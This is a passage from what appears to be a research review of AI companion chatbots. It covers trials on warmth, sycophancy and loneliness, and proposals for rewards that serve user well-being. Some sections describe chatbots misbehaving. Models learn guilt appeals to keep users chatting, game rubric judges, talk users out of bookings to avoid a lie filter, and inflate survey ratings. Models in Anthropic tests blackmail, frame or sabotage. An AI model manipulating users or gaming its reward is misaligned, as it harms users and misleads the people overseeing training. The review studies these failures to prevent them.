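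"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern. The sorting used only the direction of each change, so someone whose liking fell by one point counts the same as someone who came to dread the conversations. The warm chatbots also started with higher ratings and had more novelty to wear off, which alone would put more of their users in the bottom row. Habits can also form around much less intimate activities. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which word games were more habit-forming than daily chats with a companion.

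The evidence for a split between appeal and attachment is therefore suggestive. It is stronger for the group averages, where appeal faded but attachment did not, than for the claim that a particular share of users was becoming dependent.

### Health and beliefs about consciousness

A month with a relationship-seeking chatbot had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The researchers combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connection into two scores. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and the difference in social health was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out a large average harm or benefit. People felt slightly better right after talking to the warmer chatbots, but this effect shrank over the month.

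The conversation topic had a small effect. People who discussed their emotions ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed policy. Compared with people who had only one session, the policy group improved and the emotional group did not change. This suggests that the emotional conversations did no harm but took the place of something more useful. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

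The total exposure was also small. Twenty sessions of 5 to 10 minutes add up to 100 to 200 minutes, which the average active user spends on Character.AI in a day or two. We can't infer from the trial what months of heavy use would do.

Beliefs about AI changed more. Participants who had talked to relationship-seeking chatbots rated AI assistants 11 points higher on how conscious they seem. They also scored 4.9 points higher on questions about whether AI really is conscious and has feelings, though most still thought that it isn't. A single session had no significant effect on the second measure. The questions were about AI assistants in general, so a month with one chatbot that talked about its feelings changed what people believed about other AI assistants.

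### The ChatGPT voice trial

An earlier trial by MIT and OpenAI also varied a chatbot's manner for four weeks, but with different results. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and OpenAI's companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), both describe the experiment. Participants used a special ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them text only, a voice with an engaging personality, or a voice with a more distant, professional personality. They also assigned a type of conversation. Some people got daily personal prompts, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, some got practical ones, such as learning to budget, and some could talk about anything.

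The study had nine groups of about 109 people each. The researchers measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, socialising with other people from 0 to 5, and emotional dependence and problematic use from 1 to 5.

Fang and colleagues' main result was that the assigned conditions had no significant effects on these four outcomes. This fits poorly with the idea that an engaging personality by itself makes people dependent.

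Phang and colleagues had reported that, after adjusting for how long people used ChatGPT, both voices were associated with less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than text. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. These comparisons are hard to interpret because participants chose how long to talk after they had been assigned a voice or a task. Suppose an engaging voice keeps people talking for twenty minutes when they would otherwise have stopped after five. They would then be compared with a different kind of person, someone who spent twenty minutes typing, and the benefit of random assignment would be lost.

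Most participants used the chatbot for little more than the required five minutes, but a few chose to use it far more. The clearest pattern was that the heaviest users socialised less and became more dependent by the end. Fang and colleagues also found worse outcomes among people who trusted the chatbot more or were more drawn to it. Heavy use may not have caused the harm, because people who are already withdrawing from friends have more time and more reason to talk to a chatbot. The most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set task. This could mean an engaging voice draws some people into heavy use, but the count comes from a small group.

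On average, participants were less lonely and socialised less at the end of the month than at the start. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change.

Several features of the trial made an effect of personality hard to find. Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed it. With about 327 people in each voice or text condition, the trial could easily have missed differences smaller than about a fifth of a standard deviation. People in the voice groups could also type, and the text version's replies contained emotional cues more often than those of either voice, so it was not an emotionless baseline. Kirk and colleagues compared chatbots that differed more sharply and asked about milder feelings. Both findings may therefore be right, since a warmer manner can make people a little sorrier to stop without producing dependence, as measured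 by a formal scale, within a month.

### Newer trials

No one seems to have directly replicated the steering trial yet, but a team that includes all three researchers from the study of warmth and accuracy has since randomised a closely related trait, sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) gave 1,364 Americans a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about personal dilemmas over three weeks.

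People still preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but that preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. The sycophantic version also left people slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with others. The drop in satisfaction was statistically linked to how close the chatbot came to making people feel as understood as they did by the humans in their lives. As in the steering trial, the chatbot's manner made no difference to emotional well-being.

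Over the weeks, Kirk and colleagues' participants felt less understood, while Ibrahim and colleagues' American participants felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations. The topics may explain the difference. The American participants chose from situations in which someone was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship, and the appeal of being told you are right may wear off more slowly than the appeal of a friendly manner.

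Shorter experiments help to separate the effects of agreement and friendliness. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues randomly varied whether a chatbot agreed with people, and found that people clearly preferred chatbots that validated them. A friendly style did not change people's judgements about their own social situations, though it modestly affected how they saw the chatbot.

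Culture may also matter. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) varied how humanlike and how sociable a chatbot was for 2,400 people in six countries. Participants chatted with it for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. They wrote more to the most humanlike version, but didn't trust it with more points in a game with real stakes. Brazilians were more inclined to see a humanlike chatbot as a friend and to use it again. Japanese participants were less inclined to do either when the chatbot had a humanlike style without added warmth. These differences are tentative, with about 100 people per version in each country, but they are a reason not to assume the British dose curve holds everywhere.

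### What this means for an emotional reward

Kirk and colleagues found that the appeal of their warmer chatbots faded. They conclude that developers who rely on short-term preferences, such as new users' ratings of how engaging a companion's replies are, will overestimate how much people like relationship-seeking in the long run. Asking people to choose between chatbots after a brief trial has the same weakness. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three versions for three turns each, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose the other versions to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

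Users liked the most relationship-seeking version less, so an accurate reward for appeal would not make a chatbot endlessly clingier. But appeal and attachment peaked at about the same level of relationship-seeking, so a company that was only trying to make a chatbot people enjoy could end up with the version they find hardest to leave. If a flawed reward model pushed the chatbot past that peak, users would like it less, and the company would probably move back towards the peak after an A/B test.

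These trials found small increases in attachment and no change in health over a few weeks of light use, so they do not show that such a company would be harming its average user. If someone enjoys a warm companion and is a little sad when it goes, that alone is no reason to make it colder. But because the more relationship-seeking chatbots were no more helpful, a company could turn the trait down without making its product less useful, though users would enjoy it somewhat less.

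Neither trial shows what behaviour an engagement reward would produce, because the researchers chose the behaviour themselves. Kirk and colleagues chose the trait and set its strength, and the MIT and OpenAI team wrote personalities into a system prompt. An engagement reward could make a chatbot warmer, but it could also lead it to use cliffhangers or make users feel guilty for saying goodbye, and neither trial tested those tactics. A retention reward would measure whether users come back, but the participants had to come back each day to be paid, so we don't know whether a warmer chatbot would have brought them back without the money.

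## Does using companions leave people better or worse off?

The trials in the previous section compared one chatbot with another. To learn whether using a companion at all helps or harms people, researchers have to compare users with people who spent the time differently, or follow users over time. People usually feel less lonely right after talking to a companion, but over months, the heaviest users tend to report slightly lower well-being.

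### Relief after a conversation

The best evidence of a benefit comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024). In one experiment, people recruited online spent 15 minutes on one of five activities and rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
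| Talking to a chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 (not significant) |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The companion and the other person each helped by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The other person was a stranger from the same recruitment site, so this result is only weak evidence of how companions compare with friends. The groups were also small because the researchers excluded half of the recruits for failing a comprehension check, but the results held when they included those recruits.

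A larger experiment with 1,381 people tested which features of the chatbot helped. Fifteen minutes with a caring companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points on a 100-point scale. A formal general assistant lowered it by 2.1 points, and a chatbot that would discuss only grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion made no significant difference. People rated how well the companion had heard them at 71 out of 100, against 25 for the assistant. Feeling heard explained more of the companion's advantage than how competent it seemed. So the emotional resonance that developers try to reward does seem to give people something they value.

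De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long study in which 314 people talked to the companion for 15 minutes a day and 362 only answered the loneliness questions. Each conversation lowered loneliness by about 6 points on average, but over the week loneliness fell by only about a point a day, and it fell at a similar rate in the group without a chatbot. The companion still comforted people on the seventh day, but most of the relief from each conversation wore off before the next one.

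### Compared with a person, or with no chatbot

Two weeks of daily conversations with a supportive chatbot did not reduce loneliness in a trial at the University of British Columbia. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a fellow student they didn't know, chat with an AI friend called Sam, or write a one-sentence journal entry each day. Loneliness fell only in the group that texted another student, and Sam did no better than the journal. The drop was around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

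Sam did improve the students' mood more than journaling did, and it expressed more empathy than the human partners. But students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person than to Sam. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it to feel that they matter.

The trial favoured the human partners in some ways. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* points out that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier sessions. A fellow student can also introduce someone to other friends. The researchers note that companions might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly adults, who have fewer chances to meet anyone.

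A much larger French trial found that people became lonelier. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. Compared with the control group, the people who talked to AI reported more loneliness and depressive feelings and less satisfaction with life. They also ate dinner alone more often.

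Yet they had enjoyed the conversations, so a company that asked them to rate each chat would have concluded that the month was going well.

The French trial is strong evidence that prescribing personal conversations with AI to the general public is a poor remedy for loneliness. It is weaker evidence about people who choose a companion, because the researchers assigned conversations that many participants would not otherwise have had. The control group also had no daily task, and thinking about one's personal life every day might make anyone more aware of being lonely. A journaling group like the one in Canada would have helped separate this effect from that of the AI. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations may prolong rumination and leave people less inclined to call someone or go out.

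In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the opposite experiment, taking AI away from people who already used it. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen, and blocked more than thirty of these services in their browsers. The fourteen-day group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered again. Mood and broader well-being did not change significantly.

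Most participants were not companion users. About 84% used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without AI they had asked friends, family or colleagues for help, so AI can replace human contact without being charming or pretending to care. A break from AI might help companion users more, because they have more conversation to replace, or it might deprive them of a comfort they have no substitute for. Zhao and colleagues recruited only people willing to stop for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent. Participants knew which group they were in, so some may have made an extra effort to see people.

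### A year with Character.AI

Trials of a few weeks can't show what happens to people who use a companion for a year. *Living with AI Companions*, published in September 2026, surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again after an average of twelve months. Participants rated six statements about their well-being, such as "I am satisfied with my life." The study also measured how much they told the chatbots about themselves, whether they used them for companionship, and how intensively. The intensity score combined time spent per day with signs of attachment, such as feeling they would be sorry if the chatbots disappeared.

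Sustained use was linked to slightly lower well-being. Someone whose use at the start was one standard deviation more intense than average would be expected to have well-being 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later through continued heavy use. Early use had no significant direct link to later well-being.

The paper's abstract says that less time with other people in person mainly explains the association, but its figures suggest a smaller role. A person one standard deviation higher in intensity at the second survey had well-being about 0.08 standard deviations lower, and reduced in-person contact accounted for about 0.02 of that. The remaining 0.06 was not statistically significant, but this doesn't mean it was zero.

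The order of events is also uncertain. The researchers measured time spent with people only in the second survey, along with later chatbot use and well-being. Someone whose friends moved away during the year might have become unhappy and then started talking to Character.AI more. Their three answers would be the same as those of someone whose chatbot use had reduced their time with friends. Adjusting for well-being in the first survey doesn't solve this, because the friends moved away afterwards.

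Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. People who had reported higher well-being at the start or had used chatbots most intensively were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for such differences but could not account for any they had not measured.

### Do companions make people lonely, or do lonely people use companions?

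Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for twelve months. When people increased their social use of chatbots, they later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but more chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected.

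This could be a cycle in which lonely people turn to a chatbot and become lonelier. But the evidence for each half of the cycle comes from a different measure, and Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory. Their evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is stronger than their evidence that chatbots cause loneliness, because it comes from the broader and more stable measure.

Reverse causation is an even bigger problem when researchers survey people only once. A study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, by some of the researchers behind the Character.AI follow-up, found that well-being was lowest among people who confided most in their companions, especially those with few human ties. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) presents this as evidence that confiding in a chatbot has the opposite effect to confiding in a friend. A simpler explanation is that people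 going through a divorce or depression have more to confide, and people without close friends have nobody else to tell.

People also bring their own habits of attachment to a chatbot. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 companion users and had 110 of them talk to a plain chatbot called Study Bot once a week for four weeks. How people saw their own companion strongly predicted how they would see Study Bot, and from the third week their views of the two began to converge. The study can't show whether anyone was better off, because it had no group without a chatbot and measured only attachment and the intensity of the relationship. But it does show that self-selection is a serious concern. If some people become attached even to a generic chatbot after three short conversations, then differences between heavy and light users of Character.AI may partly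 predate their use of the app.

Self-selection can't explain the French result, because the researchers randomly chose who would talk to AI. It also can't explain why people became less lonely when they gave up ChatGPT. Reverse causation probably accounts for some of the association in the long surveys, but the trials make it unlikely to account for all of it.

### Who is most affected?

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* found that most people used ChatGPT in neutral or practical ways, but that a small number of heavy users had conversations that were often emotional. The study combined OpenAI's trial with an automated analysis that looked for signs of emotion in conversations, paying particular attention to voice mode and the heaviest users. The analysis covered almost 40 million conversations, according to The Star's *Generative AI* (2025). As in the trial,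 the heaviest use went with signs of emotional dependence and less socialising.

The platform analysis shows that this group exists outside a paid experiment, but it can't show that heavy use caused the dependence. Daily usage time alone may also be a poor guide to who is at risk. In the trial where people gave up AI, those who had used ChatGPT for more minutes a day did not benefit more than others, but those who had held an account for longer did, perhaps because AI had become a bigger part of their routines.

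Lonely people stand to benefit most from a companion but may also be at the greatest risk of harm. In OpenAI's trial, people who were lonelier at the start had worse outcomes at the end. But Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. This doesn't establish that the chatbot caused the improvement, but it fits the Canadian researchers' suggestion that companions may help people with few opportunities to meet others.

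Lonely people also have more influence on an engagement reward. De Freitas and colleagues analysed two days of conversations on the Cleverbot app and found that those mentioning loneliness lasted 34 minutes on average, compared with 18 minutes for the rest. A company that trains on the messages from all these conversations will learn disproportionately from lonely users.

For some people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no support at all. *Engagement-Optimized Care* followed 18 American users of general chatbots for up to six months. One participant had stopped therapy because of the cost and said talking to a chatbot made them feel much less lonely. Another, who worked remotely and saw few people, used Claude as a "pseudo friend". Several had begun with practical tasks and moved on to personal matters without noticing. They worried about becoming dependent but continued because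 therapists had long waiting lists or because they didn't want to burden their friends. A trial that compares a chatbot with a willing human partner doesn't test the choice these people face.

Good evidence is scarcest for adolescents. The year-long Character.AI study, the French trial and the week-long loneliness experiment all recruited adults, and the students in Canada were at university. Some of the gravest reported harms involve younger users, including the 14-year-old whose mother sued Character.AI after his suicide. Teenagers are still learning how to handle conflict and rejection, so a companion that is always available could plausibly affect them more than it affects adults, for better or worse, and studies of adults can't show whether it does.

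### Telling comfort from dependence

If companions do little harm to most people and a lot to a few, it matters whether a company can identify those few. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to do this from conversations alone. It distinguishes ordinary reliance from overreliance, which is close to emotional dependence. Reliance counts as overreliance when it is compulsive, excludes other people or reduces the user's autonomy. The paper records harm separately, because a person can rely heavily on a companion without being harmed.

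The taxonomy lists 35 kinds of harm and 14 behaviours that may indicate overreliance. Three to five people coded each of 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. The researchers left out histories that were only story-centred role-play, since a user who writes "I can't live without you" for a character isn't describing their own feelings.

At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63% of the histories, but this doesn't mean that 63% of users were dependent. The two most common behaviours, treating the chatbot as a genuine companion and sharing one's private life with it, are how the products are meant to be used. Behaviours closer to the definition of overreliance were much rarer.

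| Behaviour | Histories in which it appeared, out of 114 |
|---|---|
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 58 |
| Sharing one's private life | 35 |
| Depending on the AI for emotional support | 16 |
| Letting the AI decide emotional questions | 13 |
| Saying that only the AI meets one's needs | 5 |
| Saying there is no need to talk to others | 5 |
| Returning compulsively | 1 |

The behaviours were also very unevenly distributed. Just five histories contained 61% of all the user messages that showed any of them.

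The coders found harm connected to the chatbot in 12 histories, or about one in ten. Some cases were clearly painful, such as when a man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him and it responded by asking for his name. Others are debatable. The researchers counted it as a harm when a user who found a chatbot comforting realised through the conversation how lonely they had been. That realisation hurts, but it might also lead someone to phone a friend. The researchers counted another user's thanks for the relief a chatbot had given her as a sign of dependency.

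Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether language models could find the 14 behaviours automatically. They scored each detector with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if the detector finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms. For twelve behaviours, at least one detector scored 0.70 or more. The best score for emotional dependence on the AI was 0.78. Because the data contained so few examples, no detector found any cases of compulsive return or of users saying they had no need to talk to others, which are among the clearest signs of overreliance.

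These scores would be much lower in an app. One message in five showed the behaviour in the tests, but only about 1.4% of users' messages in the full set of conversations showed emotional dependence. A detector that caught 80% of real cases and wrongly flagged 5% of other messages would be right about 80% of its flags in the test, but only about 18% at the 1.4% rate. The scores are also somewhat optimistic because the researchers reported the best of many detector set-ups for each behaviour.

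A company therefore shouldn't restrict someone's account because of one flagged message. Repeated flags over several weeks would be more reliable, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding to recurring patterns. However, their data were limited for studying such patterns, because half of the users with timestamped histories had donated conversations that spanned less than three hours.

### When a companion changes or disappears

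Well-being surveys of current users don't capture the harm of losing a companion. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some of its users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to research cited by Nguyen and colleagues. Some users also mourned their ChatGPT companions after OpenAI retired GPT-4o, although they had lost only the personality they knew and still had the app and their accounts.

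A companion can also change without an announcement to explain why. One woman in the taxonomy study told Alaric, a chatbot she regarded as her partner, that it used to send her poems and flowers but no longer did. She thought it had lost interest in the relationship. She had also told Alaric that it had helped keep her alive, so her attachment may have helped her a great deal and still left her exposed to a change she couldn't control.

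Grief over a companion that has changed is a real harm, and the company's decisions can cause or reduce it. After an update, a user may not know whether the change is permanent, whereas a person who moves away can explain why and stay in touch.

### How both sides can be right

The experiments showing relief and the studies showing harm mostly measure different things. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt within minutes of a conversation, while Fréget and colleagues asked about a month that included the dinners people ate alone. Someone who feels lonely one evening might feel better after fifteen minutes with a companion and so not call their sister. They have a pleasant evening if this happens once, but if it happens most nights, their sister may stop expecting the call and they may end up lonelier.

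Talking to a companion doesn't replace human contact for someone who has no one to call. This is probably the main reason to expect different effects on different people, so what someone would otherwise have done with their time is more informative than how much of it they spend with a companion.

Averages can also hide serious harm to a small group of users. Suppose that out of 1,000 users, 950 end the year one point better off on a 100-point scale of well-being, and 50 end it 20 points worse off. The average falls by 0.05 points, which no trial described here could distinguish from zero, so a trial would find no average effect even though every user's well-being had changed. A pattern like this is plausible because emotional use in OpenAI's data and overreliance in the donated conversations were both concentrated among some users, although nobody has measured how large the harmed group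 is.

On current evidence, companions do comfort people, though usually briefly, and regular personal use probably makes the average adult slightly lonelier. The small average effect is somewhat reassuring for a typical user, but much less so for a lonely person who talks to a companion for hours a day.

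## Which rewards would serve the user's interests?

A company that wants to comfort people without harming lonely users who talk for hours has to change what it rewards. Companies have already tried leaving users' behaviour out of the reward and scoring replies against written rules about emotional reliance. Researchers have proposed other changes, including ratings that users give weeks later, rewards for whole conversations, a cap on dependence and limits that users set. Anderson and colleagues argue for several of these proposals in their August 2026 paper on optimising language models for well-being, but report no trials.

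### Leaving behaviour out of the reward

The simplest change is to remove reply counts, session lengths and return visits from the reward used in reinforcement learning. The chatbot then learns only from a quality score, such as annotators' judgements of the fiction, and the company uses behavioural data only to look for problems. Meta made part of this change when it found that a chatbot could exploit its user-signal models. KuaiRP's reward for format, length and variety uses no behavioural data.

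Removing engagement from the reward removes the direct incentive for the guilt appeal in the farewell example, which scored well only because users wrote back. But annotators' choices and A/B tests can still favor engagement, so the company would also have to change its annotator instructions and release criteria.

Meta built a popular character model with little direct training on behaviour, but this doesn't show that users are better off.

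### What OpenAI and Anthropic say about engagement

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, forbids them to pursue revenue or upselling for OpenAI as a goal. Neither developers nor users can override this rule. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the approved reply says that the free plan may be enough. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that the company aims to optimise for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them.

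The rule against pursuing revenue covers the model's goals, but a model can retain users without having that goal. If training has made guilt appeals common, the model will write them anyway. The rule also lets businesses that build on OpenAI's models use them for their own aims. In another example, a shop's chatbot follows instructions to steer customers towards the shop's products. A companion app could also instruct a model to promote the app's subscriptions, although a separate principle forbids using the models for targeted or large-scale manipulation.

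Anthropic's standard is closer to reflective preference. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such friends because they benefit from the friendship, not out of compulsion. Relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too.

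Anthropic uses this document in training, but it covers the company's general-access models and not every specialised one. It also leaves open the practical problem of finding out what a person would endorse.

### Scoring replies against a rubric

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports the most detailed published results for a rubric on emotional reliance. OpenAI wrote a guide that distinguishes healthy use from signs of exclusive attachment, such as neglecting relationships or obligations, and describes good and bad replies. The company used the guide to train an updated GPT-5 and evaluate it.

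| Test of emotional reliance | Comparison model | Result for the updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated grading of over 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5 from August 2025 (50% compliant) | 97% compliant |
| Clinicians' ratings of 507 replies | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |
| OpenAI's estimate for recent real use | GPT-5 from August 2025 | About 80% fewer non-compliant replies |

These are large improvements, and clinicians confirmed that the replies were better. But the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the three mental-health areas OpenAI studied. A model that meets an automated grader's criteria 97% of the time may therefore have learned to follow OpenAI's guide more closely than any standard clinicians share.

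The results also describe only what ChatGPT wrote. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of people active in a given week showed possible signs of heightened attachment, but it did not report whether the new replies made those people less dependent.

Later models did not always keep the gains. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published two weeks later, both new models did slightly worse than their predecessors on the emotional-reliance test. Early data from real use also showed a decline for the Instant model, though with low confidence, but an improvement for the Thinking model. Test results can differ from real use because the test's prepared conversations are close to a worst case. They are typically very long and contain bad replies from older models.

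A newer voice model, GPT-Live-1, scored 0.82 on OpenAI's voice version of the test, compared with 0.88 for the previous voice mode. OpenAI had built that test around cases the older system handled badly, which should have favoured the newer one. GPT-6 Astra, however, beat its predecessor on a version for users under 18. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained the model not to engage in romantic role-play with those users or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. Because a newer model can score worse than the one it replaces, a company that relies on a rubric has to repeat the test with every release.

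### A rubric for goodbyes

A companion app could write a narrower rubric for the moment when a user says they are leaving. A reply would pass if it

- lets the user go in that same message,
- doesn't claim that the character will suffer,
- doesn't demand an answer, and
- doesn't belittle the people the user is going to see.

Adding these points to a score for storytelling would let a good enough twist outweigh a failure. The company could instead multiply:

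$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{story}}(x,y) \times g(x,y)$$

where $g$ is 1 if the reply passes every item and 0 if it fails any. A brilliant scene that ends with the smuggler captain grabbing Ilse's arm would then earn nothing. The cliffhanger about her father's handwriting is harder to judge. It might pass if the captain says the map can wait until tomorrow, and fail if she asks for an explanation now.

A chatbot can game such a rubric by learning the phrases that the judge approves. In OpenAI's example of a good reply, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. ChatGPT answers that they "deserve connection with others too", then asks what makes talking to it feel easier. The user hadn't said they were leaving, and the question could help them think about their friendships, but it also invites another message. A chatbot trained on many such examples could learn to praise human friendship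 in every reply while keeping the user in the chat.

A chatbot can also learn harmful behavior that the judge fails to detect. When Williams and colleagues used a judge to filter out lies about failed bookings, their chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

### Does training on the test carry over?

A chatbot can also pass a test because its training resembled the test, and still behave badly elsewhere. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), with a different kind of misbehaviour. Their tests put an AI in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, frame them for a crime or sabotage research to get its way.

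Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations that resembled the tests and in which the assistant always behaved well. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant's replies also discussed its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

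Another dataset, in which the user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, generalised better. It worked as well on the original tests as a dataset 28 times its size that resembled those tests, and it had the best overall score on the broader audit. The quality of the replies was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

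If companions generalise in the same way, one trained on a thousand stock goodbyes could score perfectly on farewells and still act jealous when the user mentions a date. A developer could try the equivalent of the advice dataset, such as conversations in which a user asks what to do about a friend who sulks whenever the user goes home. The developer should also keep some tests, such as CoMPASS or EUDAIMONIA, out of training. Blackmail by an AI agent is very different from clinginess in a character, so the earlier result may not carry over to companions, but it justifies running the experiment.

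Askell and Carlsmith give a related reason to avoid rigid rules. If Anthropic trained Claude to recommend professional help whenever emotions come up, even when this wasn't in the person's interest, Claude might learn that it cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the person. A rubric that awards a point for every mention of friends or therapists carries the same risk.

### Ratings that arrive later

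Instead of judging replies itself, a company could ask users a week later, "Are you glad of the time you spent with this character?" It would convert the answer to a number $R$ between 0 and 1 and train a reward model to predict it from the week's conversations $h$, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(r_\theta(h) - R\big)^2$$

Anderson and colleagues propose asking users who opt in follow-up questions days or weeks later. They would use the answers only for evaluation until researchers had validated them for training. Studies could use established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, and ask about what the user had discussed, for instance whether they regret a decision.

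Participants in the French trial enjoyed conversations that left them lonelier after a month, which is indirect evidence that later ratings would add information. But a delayed rating can reflect regret only about things the user has noticed, and people misled by a chatbot might still be grateful a week later.

The people who answer may also be unrepresentative of all users. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 users are happy with their week and 30% of them reply to the survey, while 100 regret it and only 5% reply, because most of them have deleted the app. The company would receive 270 happy answers and 5 unhappy ones, and conclude that fewer than 2% of users have regrets, when the true figure is 10%. To correct this, it would have to seek answers from people who have left.

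A chatbot could inflate its survey ratings by being especially charming just before the survey, or by making the user feel that a low rating would hurt the character. The company can make both harder by asking at random times, outside the chat and not in the character's voice. These measures wouldn't help if months of conversation had changed what the user is glad about.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

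It is hard to tell from one rating for a week of conversation which of several hundred replies earned it. Anderson and colleagues illustrate this with the example of a user who keeps asking whether someone's ambiguous behaviour means they are interested. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeating it over several weeks can delay an honest look at the relationship, even though no single reply would score badly.

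They describe three kinds of signal, ordered from least to most resource-intensive. The first scores each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. The second is a value model that predicts, partway through a conversation, how it will turn out. The third compares whole conversations by their eventual results, preferring those that led to clarity over those that ended in regret, such as "I wish I'd seen it sooner."

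The value model can spread a late reward over earlier replies by a method called potential-based shaping. Let $\Phi(s_t)$ be the predicted chance, after $t$ replies, that the user will later be glad of the conversation. Each reply then earns the change it makes in the prediction:

$$r_t = \Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})$$

When the follow-up arrives, the company adds the difference between the real outcome $R$ and the last prediction. Suppose the prediction starts at 0.60. An empty reassurance lowers it to 0.50, for a reward of −0.10. A question that helps the user see the pattern then raises it to 0.75, for a reward of +0.25. A week later the user says they are glad ($R = 1$), which adds 0.25. The total is 0.40, which equals the real outcome minus the starting prediction.

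Errors in the value model don't change which strategy gets the highest total reward, because the intermediate predictions cancel out. The chatbot can't gain by inflating a prediction, since the final correction subtracts any excess reward. But if most users never answer the follow-up and the company uses the last prediction in place of $R$, the chatbot can increase its total reward by exploiting the value model's errors.

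A chatbot trained on a reward that covers a month could also learn a month-long strategy for changing what the user wants, so developers should probably use the longest horizons only for evaluation until they trust the outcome measure.

### Putting a cap on dependence

A company unwilling to give up engagement as a goal could limit the harm it accepts in pursuing it. Anderson and colleagues want training to put explicit bounds on failures such as manipulation and unjustified agreement. For dependence, the objective would be

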